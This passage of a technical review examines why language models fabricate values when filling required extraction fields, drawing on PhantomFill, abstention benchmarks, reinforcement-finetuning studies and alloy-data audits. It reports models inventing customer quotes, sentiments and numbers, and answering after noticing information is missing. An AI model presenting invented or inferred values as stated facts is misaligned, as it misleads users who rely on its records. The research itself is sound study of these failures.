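In the main experiment, Usman only asked for JSON, so a model could still answer in prose. When a further experiment used constrained decoding on five of the open-weight models, they fabricated in 98 to 100% of trials without an escape value, which is close to inevitable when the schema allows nothing else.

In the more informative version, which offered an escape value, all five models fabricated in every trial. None of them used the escape value for the sentiment, themes or representative reaction. The only uses were for a fourth field, the level of controversy, nine by Qwen2.5 7B and three by Llama 3.1 8B. In a typical record, the model called the reaction "positive", listed three themes, quoted a reaction that nobody wrote, and then reported insufficient evidence on controversy.

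Usman concludes that the models can produce the escape value but do not use it when doing so would mean giving no answer. A simpler explanation, at least for sentiment, is that a model might treat 12,400 likes as a sign of a positive reaction and find no similar cue for controversy. The supposed pattern is also based on only two of the five models, since the other three never used the escape value.

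Usman also tested an instruction not to infer sentiment and to state explicitly when there was no reaction data. In prose answers, it cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it had no effect on GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or the two Gemma models. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it returned null in every field, and Opus continued to avoid fabrication.

This arm had only ten trials per model, and ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 72% under the 95% interval Usman uses elsewhere. The prose figures also come from an earlier version of the task, so the comparison differs in wording as well as format. The instruction also conflicted with the schema, which had no place for missing data. It would make more sense for developers to combine the instruction with an escape value, but Usman reports no results for that combination.

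### Closed lists, free text and support tickets

A second set of inputs consists of twenty customer support tickets. Each lists details such as the length of a call and the customer's earlier contacts, but in place of the transcript it has a note that the call was not transcribed. GPT-5.5 again fabricated in 0% of trials when answering in prose, 0% when the format included an escape value, and 100% when the format had required fields.

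GPT-5.5 filled in the required sentiment field for all twenty tickets, often with a word like "frustrated" after reading that the ticket was high priority and that the customer had called three times before. It made up complaints in three tickets but never made up a quote. Instead, it wrote that no quote was available, which is possible in a text field but not in a closed list.

GPT-5.5 fabricated 23 of 60 field values, or 38%. The 100% rate means every record had at least one such value. These counts contradict the claim in Usman's abstract that the model "quotes customers it never heard". "Frustrated" is also an inferred value, which is a different sort of error from an invented quotation. It is a reasonable suspicion based on real details in the ticket, but it becomes misleading when the record presents it as the customer's reported mood.

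The three Claude models fabricated nothing on the tickets in any format. With required fields, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose every time. Opus returned valid JSON that a program could read, but in its own format, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. When the tickets included the transcripts, these three models and GPT-5.5 filled every required field correctly, so the refusals depended on the missing evidence.

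Sonnet fabricated values in 90% of the required-field trials on social media posts but in none on the tickets. Usman suggests that Sonnet may have been trained to treat inventing a customer's words as more harmful than inventing a description of a crowd, but also notes that the ticket schema requires a verbatim quote, which makes the problem obvious. Under either explanation, a low fabrication rate on one kind of document doesn't predict a low rate on another.

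### How much the format explains

The answer format explains very little of the fabrication in most of the open-weight models. Eight of the nine fabricated values in at least 82% of their prose answers, and the average across all nine rose from about 91% in prose to 100% with required JSON fields. The main exception is Gemma 4 E4B, which rose from 65% to 100%. For Haiku, the required schema reduced fabrication from 55% to zero.

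Part of the difference between prose and JSON may also come from the scoring, because a language model judged the prose and a program scored the JSON. A second judge agreed with the first on 93% of the prose answers, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.61. This uncertainty couldn't explain GPT-5.5's jump from 2% to 100%, but it makes smaller differences less reliable.

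Usman's claim that all nine open-weight models ignore the escape value is also too strong. Gemma 4 26B fabricated in 88% of prose trials but 60% of trials with an escape value, so the option probably reduced its fabrication. For the other eight models, adding an escape value would not have been enough to prevent fabrication.

Usman also concludes that resistance to fabrication comes from training and not from a model's size, because Haiku and Opus mostly refuse to fill in the required schema while Sonnet, which sits between them, fills it in. This shows that resistance doesn't rise steadily with capability within one model family. But the finished models differ in many ways, and Usman gives no parameter counts. Training probably does matter, since common methods reward answering over abstaining, but isolating its effect would take an experiment that varies only the training.

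The larger commercial models also ran through their vendors' coding tools, which may add instructions that Usman could not see. Usman argues that these instructions would make the measured effect smaller, but they could just as well make it larger, since vendors have good reason to tell a model to deliver output in the requested format.

Anthropic's *Define tools* says that Haiku models may infer missing parameters when they call a tool, whereas Opus 4.8 asks for clarification when needed. But Haiku refused every required schema in PhantomFill, so its behaviour seems to depend heavily on the task.

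### Asking for a format and enforcing it

PhantomFill does not cleanly test the masking arithmetic on any model. GPT-5.5 usually declined when answering in prose, but Usman never ran it under constrained decoding. It switched to fabricating when it was asked to fill in a schema, even without constrained decoding. The five models that Usman ran under constrained decoding rarely declined in prose, so the mask had few abstentions to remove.

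Research on ordinary questions also suggests that asking for structured output reduces accuracy more than enforcing it does. *The Format Tax* (2026) tested models on the same prompt for structured output with and without a constraint on the decoder. Most of the loss in accuracy was already present without the constraint: 24.1% of previously correct answers became wrong without it, and 25.9% with it.

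Asking for JSON also affects which answer a model gives when many are acceptable. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, asked models for one example from each of 31 broad categories. Answers varied less when the prompt asked for JSON, even with no schema or enforcement. In 28 categories, the most common answer stayed the same but made up a larger share of responses. Parikh did not test extraction, but if guesses in an extraction record behave similarly, a model that invents a mean age will be even more likely to give the typical one when asked for JSON.

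*Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) comes closest to an independent test of enforcement. The model chooses a software tool for a user's request or answers "None" if no tool fits. Each of 200 requests appears twice, once with the right tool among ten candidates and once with that tool removed. The prompt always explains the "None" option, and the constrained decoder always permits it.

Lee compared three settings with identical prompts. In the first, the model could write up to 256 tokens. In the second, the software stopped it at the end of the first line. In the third, the model also had to choose one of the ten tool names or "None". Lee tested three small versions of Qwen3 in English and Korean over 36,000 requests. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the first setting to the third.

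| Model and language | No tool fits | A tool fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| 1.7B, English | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| 1.7B, Korean | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| 4B, English | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| 4B, Korean | +1.5 | +62.7 |

In four of the six cases, the constraint clearly made the models worse at declining, although "None" was always available. They also became better at choosing a tool when one fit. One would expect both changes if the constraint made the models more likely to name a tool, whether or not one fit.

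The three settings also separate the effect of stopping early from the effect of restricting the choice. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping at the first line lowered accuracy on the no-tool requests by 20.0 points, and restricting the choice raised it by 19.5. Comparing only free and constrained output would have shown a change of −0.5 points and hidden both effects. Lee examined 698 abstentions that the restriction had turned from wrong to right and found that 545 had previously contained no readable answer, so the restriction mostly made the output readable and did little to improve the decision.

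Lee's findings support the idea that a model under constrained decoding can still output another value when an escape value is available. They don't show how large the effect would be in document extraction with a bigger model. The English results suggest that the effect may shrink as models get larger, but Lee tested no model above four billion parameters and used only one inference system.

Letting the model write freely first may reduce the distortion. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* proposes an unconstrained draft followed by a constrained answer based on it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the share of answers that were both correct and valid from 15.24% to 39.0% for a one-billion-parameter model. In extraction, a draft would at least let the model note that a value is missing, but the final schema would still need a way to record this.

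### Numbers and prescribed placeholders

PhantomFill covers sentiment, themes and quotations, while many extraction schemas consist mostly of numbers. Required number fields probably have the same problem, because a number, like a closed list, has no room for a disclaimer. A model that writes "no quote available" in a text field can't do the same in a field for mean age. There appears to be no independent replication of PhantomFill, and no controlled test that compares required and nullable number fields. Benchmarks whose inputs always contain the answers, such as *LLMStructBench* (2026), can't measure this problem.

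The prompt in the image benchmark *SO-Bench* prescribes placeholders for required fields that the model can't fill. Unless the schema defines a default, the model must enter 0 for a number, or the lowest valid value if the number has a minimum. A yes-or-no field gets false, and a date gets 1 January 1970. If a list needs at least three items, the model must create three, using the same rules for each.

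The same prompt includes an instruction never to hallucinate values. These placeholders are predictable and so easier to manage than free guesses, but readers can mistake the numbers for real data. Under these rules, a trial with no reported mean age would get an age of 0, which most readers would notice. If the schema set a minimum age of 18, the value would be 18. An unreported number of dropouts would become 0, which is plausible.

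*SO-Bench* uses the same rules to produce its reference answers, so a placeholder in the right field counts as correct. Its scores therefore can't separate values read from an image from defaults set by the rules. All six models matched fewer fields through vendors' structured-output services than with prompting, with Gemini 2.5 Pro falling from 76.2% to 71.8%. Enforcing the output format may have made the models read the images less accurately. But if the requests to the services left out the placeholder rules, some of the difference would reflect different defaults.

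A model can also default to zero without a rule. In an example from *TrustDABench* (2026), a benchmark for data analysis, Qwen3.6-27B had to count the people who appeared in both of two lists. It found that one file was missing, wrote code to print 0 in that case, and reported 0 as the answer. The true count was unknown, but a reader of the result would conclude that the lists had nobody in common.

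Models can also make up numbers to keep a document consistent. *LAVA* (2026), a paper on auditing financial documents, describes a case in which the system invented a deduction so that the figures would add up to the stated total. In another case, the schema had a separate field for whether a start date was present. The document gave no start date, but the system entered the payment date as the start date and marked it as present. These are individual examples without error rates, but they show that the problem extends to numbers and dates, and that a system may fill in a missing value even when the schema lets it record that the value is absent.

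Some systems handle missing numbers well when they can leave a field empty. *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (2026) evaluates a system that searches medical records before filling in fields. Reviewers accepted 98.1% of the 213 numbers it entered and 98.4% of the 678 number fields it left blank. The study had no version with required fields, so it can't show how much the option to leave fields blank contributed to these results.

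### Abstaining when the answer is there

An escape value can also lead a model to omit correct answers. The same clinical system left 202 date fields empty, and reviewers accepted only 69.8% of those blanks. The other 61 or so should have been filled or otherwise handled. Counting only made-up values would miss these failures.

Experiments with true-or-false questions show that the option itself can cause some abstentions. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), researchers took answerable questions to which models had replied "Unknown" and asked them again without that option. The models then got about 66% right. Guessing would give 50%, so if a share $\alpha$ of the answers was known all along and the rest were coin flips, then

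$$\alpha+\frac{1-\alpha}{2}=0.66$$

and $\alpha$ is 0.32. A separate analysis of the models' written reasoning put the share at 41%. Roughly a third or more of these abstentions therefore came from the presence of the option and not from a lack of knowledge. The questions tested general knowledge, so the share could be quite different for a model with a document in front of it.

Removing a strict output format would not by itself solve the problem, because models also misjudge when to act even when they can reply in ordinary language. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) tested seven models on function calls, some of which lacked a value the user needed to supply. On 107 pairs of such tasks, the models correctly decided whether to act or hold back 70.1% to 82.2% of the time.

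Training a model to abstain more can make it abstain indiscriminately. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) examines how small models trained to imitate larger ones answer multiple-choice questions that include an option to decline. Each attempted fix that added refusals to the training data taught the model to choose that option whenever it was available. Such a model would score well on PhantomFill's unanswerable posts but would also leave a field empty when the document contained the answer, so a test of escape values also needs answerable inputs.

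## Experiments on training and reasoning

In PhantomFill, GPT-5.5 filled in the required fields for every post and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused every time, so the answer format can't be the only cause of unsupported values. Differences in how developers train their models could also affect whether a model leaves a field blank, as could the long reasoning that many models now write before they answer. Most experiments on these two factors use exam-style questions, so their results may not fully apply to extraction.

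### When a guess pays

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because the usual tests reward guessing. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a blank and −*c* for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is $p - c(1-p)$, which is better than a blank whenever

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If wrong answers cost nothing, the threshold is 0 and any guess with some chance of being right pays. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75% and a penalty of 9 to 90%. The paper proposes that tests state a threshold *t* in their instructions and charge $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake, which is the same formula solved for *c*. (Its own list gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.)

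Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper reviews mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a wrong guess scores no worse than admitting uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues later made the same argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

The argument accounts well for the mean age of 54 in the diabetes trial record. If the model's guess has a 10% chance of matching the real figure, entering it gains 0.1 points on average when mistakes have no penalty, and loses 2.6 points when the penalty is 3. The argument also accounts for the 39 dropouts. If "about a third" covers anything from 36 to 42 patients, 39 has roughly a one in seven chance of being exactly right, so leaving the field blank would score better even with a penalty of 1.

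This explanation doesn't account for the placebo count of 122. That value is almost certainly true, so penalizing false answers would not make a model less likely to enter it. It is still an error under strict grounding, but a model has no information about that rule unless the schema or prompt explains it. Harsher penalties for false answers would therefore remove guesses but leave most calculations in place.

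Blank fields also differ from exam questions because null can be the right answer, and some scorers give credit for it. If models still fill them, one possible reason is that they learned to always answer on tasks where a blank never earned points. The formula shows which answer earns the most points, but not whether training creates this habit or whether the habit carries over to documents.

Giving a model a document to consult doesn't remove the incentive to guess. The paper notes that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search finds no confident answer. But OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the research, points out that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain.

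### Training with no penalty for wrong answers

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) came close to testing the case where *c* is 0. In reinforcement finetuning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. On the solvable problems in this study, a correct answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0.

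The researchers trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then tested the models on problems with no answer, such as word problems with a necessary fact missing. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on one set of unanswerable word problems fell from 30% before training to 8% after. The other three models ended at 0% or 1%.

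In one of the original problems, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The altered version leaves out the starting number, so many answers are possible. The trained model added its own assumption that there were 18 numbers, worked through the algebra and answered 37.

In a second training run, the researchers replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. The table shows how often each model then declined to answer.

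| Model | Unanswerable word problems, ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems | Unanswerable factual questions, ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The training data contained only mathematics, but the models also became much better at declining unanswerable factual questions. The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems, and its average refusal rate reached about 90% when these problems made up 30% of the training set.

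This remedy added cases in which declining was the correct response, much as a scorer gives credit for a correct null, and didn't penalize wrong answers. Accuracy on solvable problems fell slightly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct dropped from 90% to 85% on school mathematics problems, and three of the models lost 7 to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems.

Before training, the models refused on average at most about a fifth of the unanswerable questions, so the name "hallucination tax" overstates what they lost. Rewarding only correct answers removed this weak tendency to abstain, and the mixed training data produced a much stronger one.

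### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before a final answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether this training affects abstention (declining to answer), using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Several of the datasets resemble extraction tasks. For example, SQuAD 2.0 has questions about short passages that don't always contain the answer, and QASPER has similar questions about research papers.

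The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, so each pair shared an architecture and original training data. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B comes from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 comes from Qwen2.5 32B. The reasoning versions declined to answer 24% less often, on average, when they should have. They did worse even on mathematics and science questions, the main focus of reasoning training.

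That average combines document questions with very different ones, such as moral dilemmas and questions about recent events, so it isn't an estimate for blank fields. A small language model judged which responses counted as abstentions, and its judgments matched human labels only 88% of the time. Both reasoning models date from early 2025, and later models may behave differently.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a series whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. The final stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, reduced abstention. But on questions with missing context, which most resemble a blank field, abstention dropped most sharply much earlier, when the model was learning to imitate example answers. The researchers suspect that few of those examples included questions with missing context. If so, reinforcement learning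 is only one way a model can learn to always answer.

A system prompt that described when to abstain increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models. The reasoning models expressed uncertainty more often in their written steps than in their final answers, so in many cases they had apparently found a reason to abstain but answered anyway.

### Noticing that information is missing, and answering anyway

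Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured these two events separately. For each question with missing information, one language model checked whether the written reasoning recognized that something was missing, and the researchers also recorded whether the final answer declined. Their main measure is the share of detected gaps that led to an abstention:

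$$A@D=\frac{\text{responses that detect the gap and abstain}}{\text{responses that detect the gap}}$$

The experiments tested two reasoning models under three conditions: in their original form, with a prompt to check for missing information first, and after a new kind of training called Judge-Then-Solve. This training teaches the model to write a verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable" before attempting a solution, and to stop if the verdict is "unanswerable".

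| Model and method | Detected the gap | Abstained | Abstained after detecting (A@D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% |
| The same, with prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% |
| The same, with Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| The same, with prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 90.4% |
| The same, with Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% |

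Both original models answered about 60% of the questions on which they had detected a gap, but most of their failures came from not detecting one. The original Qwen3 model failed to abstain on 78.9% of the questions. It didn't detect the gap on 47.1%, and it detected the gap but answered anyway on 31.8%. Judge-Then-Solve almost eliminated answers to questions where the model had detected a gap, but Qwen3 detected hardly any more gaps with it than with the prompt alone.

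It also made the models somewhat too cautious. On questions with enough information, the share of correct answers fell from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen3. Gu and colleagues ran each training setup only once, so the size of these changes is uncertain.

They also tried reinforcement learning without the verdict step, rewarding the models for abstaining when information was missing. Abstention rose from 18.6% to 52.7% for DeepSeek and from 21.1% to 63.6% for Qwen3. Together with Shi and colleagues' results, this suggests that reinforcement learning can raise or lower abstention, depending on what it rewards.

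### A brief correction from one example

Two of the same researchers, Li and Gu (2026), also achieved a large improvement with much less training in *AbstentionOPSD*. They start from a problem about a 36-minute payphone call. The price drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the problem doesn't give the price before that. Reasoning models usually notice this within a few sentences, but they may then assume a starting price, write thousands more tokens and give an exact total in dollars.

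To measure how often this happens, the researchers gave 404 unanswerable questions to Qwen3-4B. A judge read only the question and the reasoning, and decided whether the reasoning had identified the missing premise. The researchers then checked whether the final answer was still unsupported. Qwen3-4B identified the missing premise in nearly four out of five cases, but still gave an unsupported answer in 42.7% of those.

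The correction uses the model as its own teacher. A frozen copy receives the question *x* with a two-sentence instruction *c*, which tells it to answer if the information is sufficient and to abstain if it isn't. The model being trained receives only the question. It writes a response *y* of *T* tokens, and training reduces the average difference between the two models' predictions at each token:

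$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\;\|\;\pi_0(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the frozen copy and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The model thus learns to behave without the instruction the way it already behaves with it. Training used only the payphone problem and no correct answers or labels. Each of the ten updates used 32 sampled responses.

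Before training, the model answered 42.7% of the questions in which it had recognized that information was missing. That share fell to 15.2% after two updates and 4.5% after ten. On the full 744-question test, the model's rate of correct abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 47.0% to 86.1%. Training on the same payphone problem with the missing price restored left that rate nearly unchanged at 45.8%, so the gain depended on the missing information.

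They also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Given a random question of each kind, it ranked the two correctly about 96% of the time on average, both before and after the correction. The activations apparently already contained information about whether a question was answerable, and training mainly changed whether the model acted on it.

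Developers who control the prompt can get much of this benefit without training. The two-sentence instruction alone raised the correct abstention rate to 74.8% and barely affected answerable questions. The trained model wrongly declined 3.2% of the answerable questions, up from none, and its accuracy on them fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. The researchers tested only Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters.

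The two studies differ on how often models miss a gap. In Li and Gu's test, Qwen3-4B detected most of the gaps, so most of its failures came from answering despite detecting the gap. The larger Qwen3 model in the earlier study missed nearly half. The tests and judges differed, so it isn't clear which result better reflects performance on long documents, where detecting a gap requires searching the whole text.

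*Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different explanation, that a model that fails to abstain has answered a question other than the one the user asked. The paper's method gives a model only the written reasoning, has it reconstruct the question, and flags the answer if the reconstruction differs from the original. The method beat the best competing method in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset.

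This description fits the dropout field quite well. A model that enters 39 has calculated a third of 118 instead of reporting how many patients left. But the method's success doesn't prove that misreading the question causes the error. A model could understand the question, notice that the information is missing and then assume a value, and its reasoning would still look like the solution to a different problem.

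### Does longer reasoning make it worse?

If reasoning encourages models to answer, more reasoning might produce more unsupported values. Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this when they varied the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With a higher limit, the model solved more answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same on one dataset and worsened on another. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

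In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) report the opposite for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. Their benchmark, which is unrelated to PhantomFill, asks about more than 60,000 made-up terms and names, such as "levamisole dermatitis". Any answer that treats one as real counts as a hallucination. When the researchers raised the reasoning setting from low to medium, the hallucination rate fell on every type of question. For made-up terms, it fell from 54.8% to 41.0% on questions about meaning and from 72.7% to 43.9% on questions about place.

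These rates include only responses that reached a final answer, and at the medium setting the model often ran out of tokens first. If the unfinished responses would have contained more hallucinations, the improvement is smaller than it looks. Jung and Gonen also report that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models, but they compare different model families. Gemma 3 12B, which they don't class as a reasoning model, had the highest rates on questions about meaning.

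The wording of the questions had a large effect. At the low setting, GPT-OSS-20B wrongly accepted 4.1% of the invented terms when asked whether they existed, but 54.8% when asked what they meant. Asking what a term means presupposes that it exists, just as a field called "mean age" presupposes that there is one to find. A model might similarly fill in the field even if it would correctly say, when asked, that the paper doesn't report a mean age, though this experiment didn't involve documents.

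Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, help explain why results vary so much. They asked 14 reasoning models factual questions without any documents and varied how long the models reasoned. With longer reasoning on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of wrong answers rose by 25 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B and by more than 15 for GPT-5 mini, but fell by 4.4 for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

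Most of these changes came from how often the models abstained. Of GPT-OSS-20B's new wrong answers, 95.0% were on questions where it had abstained when it reasoned less. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer, it abstained instead in 93.1% of cases. Longer reasoning therefore made some models more likely to answer and others less likely, with little effect on their knowledge.

GPT-OSS-20B had opposite results in the two studies. On SimpleQA it could recall details related to a real subject and gradually settle on an answer, while it had less to recall about an invented term. The studies also used different prompts and reasoning settings, and handled unfinished responses differently. For extraction, a test on one kind of missing information may therefore not predict the effect of longer reasoning on another.

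In one example from Zhao and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B first wrote that someone had received an award "maybe in 2005". It then made up supporting details, wrote that it was "fairly sure" and gave 2005 as its answer, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They also found that the wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. But the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long, so the answer probably appeared after more tokens.

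They also argue on theoretical grounds that more computation can't give a fixed model new information about an arbitrary fact. With a document in the prompt, more reasoning can help the model find a value it had overlooked or calculate the 122, but it can't reveal a mean age that the document doesn't contain.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning affects reading and inference differently. In *HalluWorld* (2026), with extended thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.1% on questions it could answer by reading the supplied context, but rose from 19.7% to 24.0% on questions about what would happen next. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern. If this carries over to extraction, reasoning would make extracted values that the source states more accurate and inferred values less accurate.

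Reasoning can also make a model less faithful to its source. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on source texts that conflicted with the model's leanings. The share of faithful responses fell from 69.6% to 54.3% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Smaller models tended to hedge or add disclaimers instead. This wasn't an extraction test either, but a model with strong expectations about a typical trial might be similarly unfaithful when extracting data from an unusual one.

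### How a number could get from the reasoning into a field

The dropout field shows how an intermediate calculation could end up as an extracted value:

1. The model reads that "about a third" of 118 patients left. In its reasoning, it divides 118 by 3, gets 39.3 and writes "roughly 39".
2. It settles on 39, even if the reasoning also notes that the paper gives no exact count.
3. It writes the record with both the document and its reasoning in view.
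4. The field accepts only a number, so the model enters 39 without the word "roughly".
5. The program saves the record and discards the reasoning.

The third step follows from how language models generate text. If *D* is the document, *S* the schema, *z* the reasoning and $r_{<t}$ the part of the record written so far, the model chooses the next token from

$$p(r_t \mid D, S, z, r_{<t})$$

The 240 in the document and the 39 in the reasoning are both earlier text that the model can copy. The model may be able to tell them apart, but an ordinary number field has no place to record the difference.

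The evidence for these steps comes from different settings:

| Step | Evidence | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| The model supplies a missing premise or number | Examples from Shi and colleagues and from Li and Gu | Mathematics problems |
| It notices the gap and answers anyway | Rates from Gu and colleagues and from Li and Gu | Mathematics, history, science and medical questions |
| The record depends on the reasoning | Follows from how models generate text, but the size of the effect is unmeasured | Any task that puts reasoning first |
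| Nothing marks the number as derived | Follows from the schema | Extraction with plain value fields |

Extraction research offers only scattered evidence that models carry numbers from their reasoning into extracted fields. The case in which a model invented a deduction to make a financial document's figures add up would fit this explanation. *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (2025) also suggests that step-by-step prompts may encourage models to invent values where data are missing. Neither example traces a specific number from the reasoning to the field.

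The question-answering experiments are also more relevant to some values than to others. Entering 54 for the mean age is much like assuming a price for the payphone call, because the necessary information is missing in both cases. But the passage contains everything needed to get 122 for the placebo group by subtraction, so the model has no reason to abstain unless the schema asks for stated values only. Training a model to act on missing information would probably do little to reduce calculated values. The 39 falls in between, since the passage supports an approximate number but not an exact one.

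Researchers could test whether derived values enter records through the model's reasoning by running the same documents and schema with and without reasoning, and counting the derived values in each set of records. They could also edit an estimate in the reasoning, for example from "roughly 39" to "roughly 41", before the model writes the record. If the field changed to 41, the number must have come from the reasoning. *GRACE* (2026) is a benchmark that labels each reasoning step by whether the source text supports it. Its method could help researchers find the step where an unsupported number first appears.

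Comparing records produced with and without reasoning would also show how many unsupported values remain when the model writes no steps. A model can subtract 118 from 240 without writing the calculation down, so turning reasoning off might leave many derived values in the record and remove the only trace of where they came from.

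## Error audits of data extracted from research papers

Researchers who build a database from published papers usually audit a sample of it before they trust the rest. The auditors compare the extracted records with the papers, or with reference answers that experts took from the papers, and sort the errors into categories such as "missing" and "incorrect". Unlike most of the experiments on training and reasoning, these audits cover real extraction tasks with long documents and many fields.

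An audit can show how often errors occur and which fields they affect, but usually not what caused them. If a model extracts 39 dropouts from a trial paper whose table lists 41, the auditor can see the error, but the model may have calculated a third of 118, copied a number from another row or misread the 41. Errors in alloy data are easier to trace because a wrong chemical composition often contains clues to which step failed.

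### Alloy compositions

In *Automated Extraction of Multicomponent Alloy Data Using Large Language Models*, Sundaram, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to build two databases from 10,829 papers on high-entropy alloys, which combine several metals in substantial proportions. One database lists the alloys in each paper's abstract and experimental section, with their processing and the properties studied. The other contains measurements from tables.

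To check the first database, the researchers compared the output for 85 papers with a review article in which experts had compiled the same information. Precision was 0.80 and recall 0.86. They counted 49 hallucinations, and all of them were wrong compositions:

| Source of the error | Number |
|---|---|
| Calculating molar ratios or atomic fractions, or reading other ways of reporting a composition | 29 |
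| Substituting one element for another | 15 |
| Adding elements that the paper doesn't mention | 5 |

The prompt required one-word responses, so the researchers presumably had to infer these causes from the wrong compositions alone.

Papers on alloys often leave the composition for the reader to calculate. In the researchers' example, a paper describes three alloys with one formula, Al<sub>x</sub>(CoCrCuFeMnNiTiV), where *x* is 11.1, 20 or 80 atomic percent. When *x* is 20, aluminium makes up 20% of the atoms and the other eight metals share the remaining 80% equally, so each makes up 10%.

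Other papers give molar ratios, the relative numbers of atoms of each element. If element *i* has the ratio $r_i$, its atomic percentage is

$$c_i = 100 \times \frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}$$

The ratios in Al<sub>0.5</sub>CoCrFeNi add up to 4.5, so aluminium makes up 0.5/4.5, or 11.1%, and each of the other metals 1/4.5, or 22.2%. A model that left aluminium out of the total would divide by 4 and get 12.5%. If it then split the remaining 87.5% equally, each of the other four metals would get 21.9%. A simple software check wouldn't catch the mistake, because this composition contains the right elements, adds up to 100% and describes an alloy that someone could make.

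Misreading the notation can produce equally believable values. If a model took the *x* = 20 in the earlier formula as a molar ratio, the ratios would add up to 28 and aluminium would be 71.4%, which looks reasonable next to the 80% alloy in the same paper. A model can also mistake weight percentages for atomic percentages. The common titanium alloy Ti-6Al-4V is 6% aluminium by weight, but about 10% of its atoms are aluminium.

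The models handled simple substitutions better than complicated ones. When a paper described replacing the copper in AlCoCrCuFeNi with molybdenum, the model correctly returned AlCoCrMoFeNi, which the review article had left out. Another paper listed several substitutions in CoCrFeMnNi, including molybdenum for chromium. The model returned CoCrMnMoNi, in which molybdenum replaces iron instead.

Sundaram and colleagues trace many of the five cases with extra elements to a different source, the worked examples in the prompt. For each paragraph, their software picked the five most similar examples from a collection, so an element copied from one of them would tend to look plausible in the answer.

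Most of the 49 errors were therefore failed derivations, not guesses. The prompt let the models enter a dash when the context was insufficient, but this helped little because the papers usually gave enough information to work out the composition. Strict grounding would not suit this database either, because it would reject AlCoCrMoFeNi along with the wrong compositions, even though a reader of the paper would not doubt that the researchers had made that alloy.

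The 49 errors don't show how often the models derived a composition, because the audit counted successful derivations as ordinary correct extractions. The models were very bad at derivation if they attempted it 60 times, but fairly good if they attempted it 600 times.

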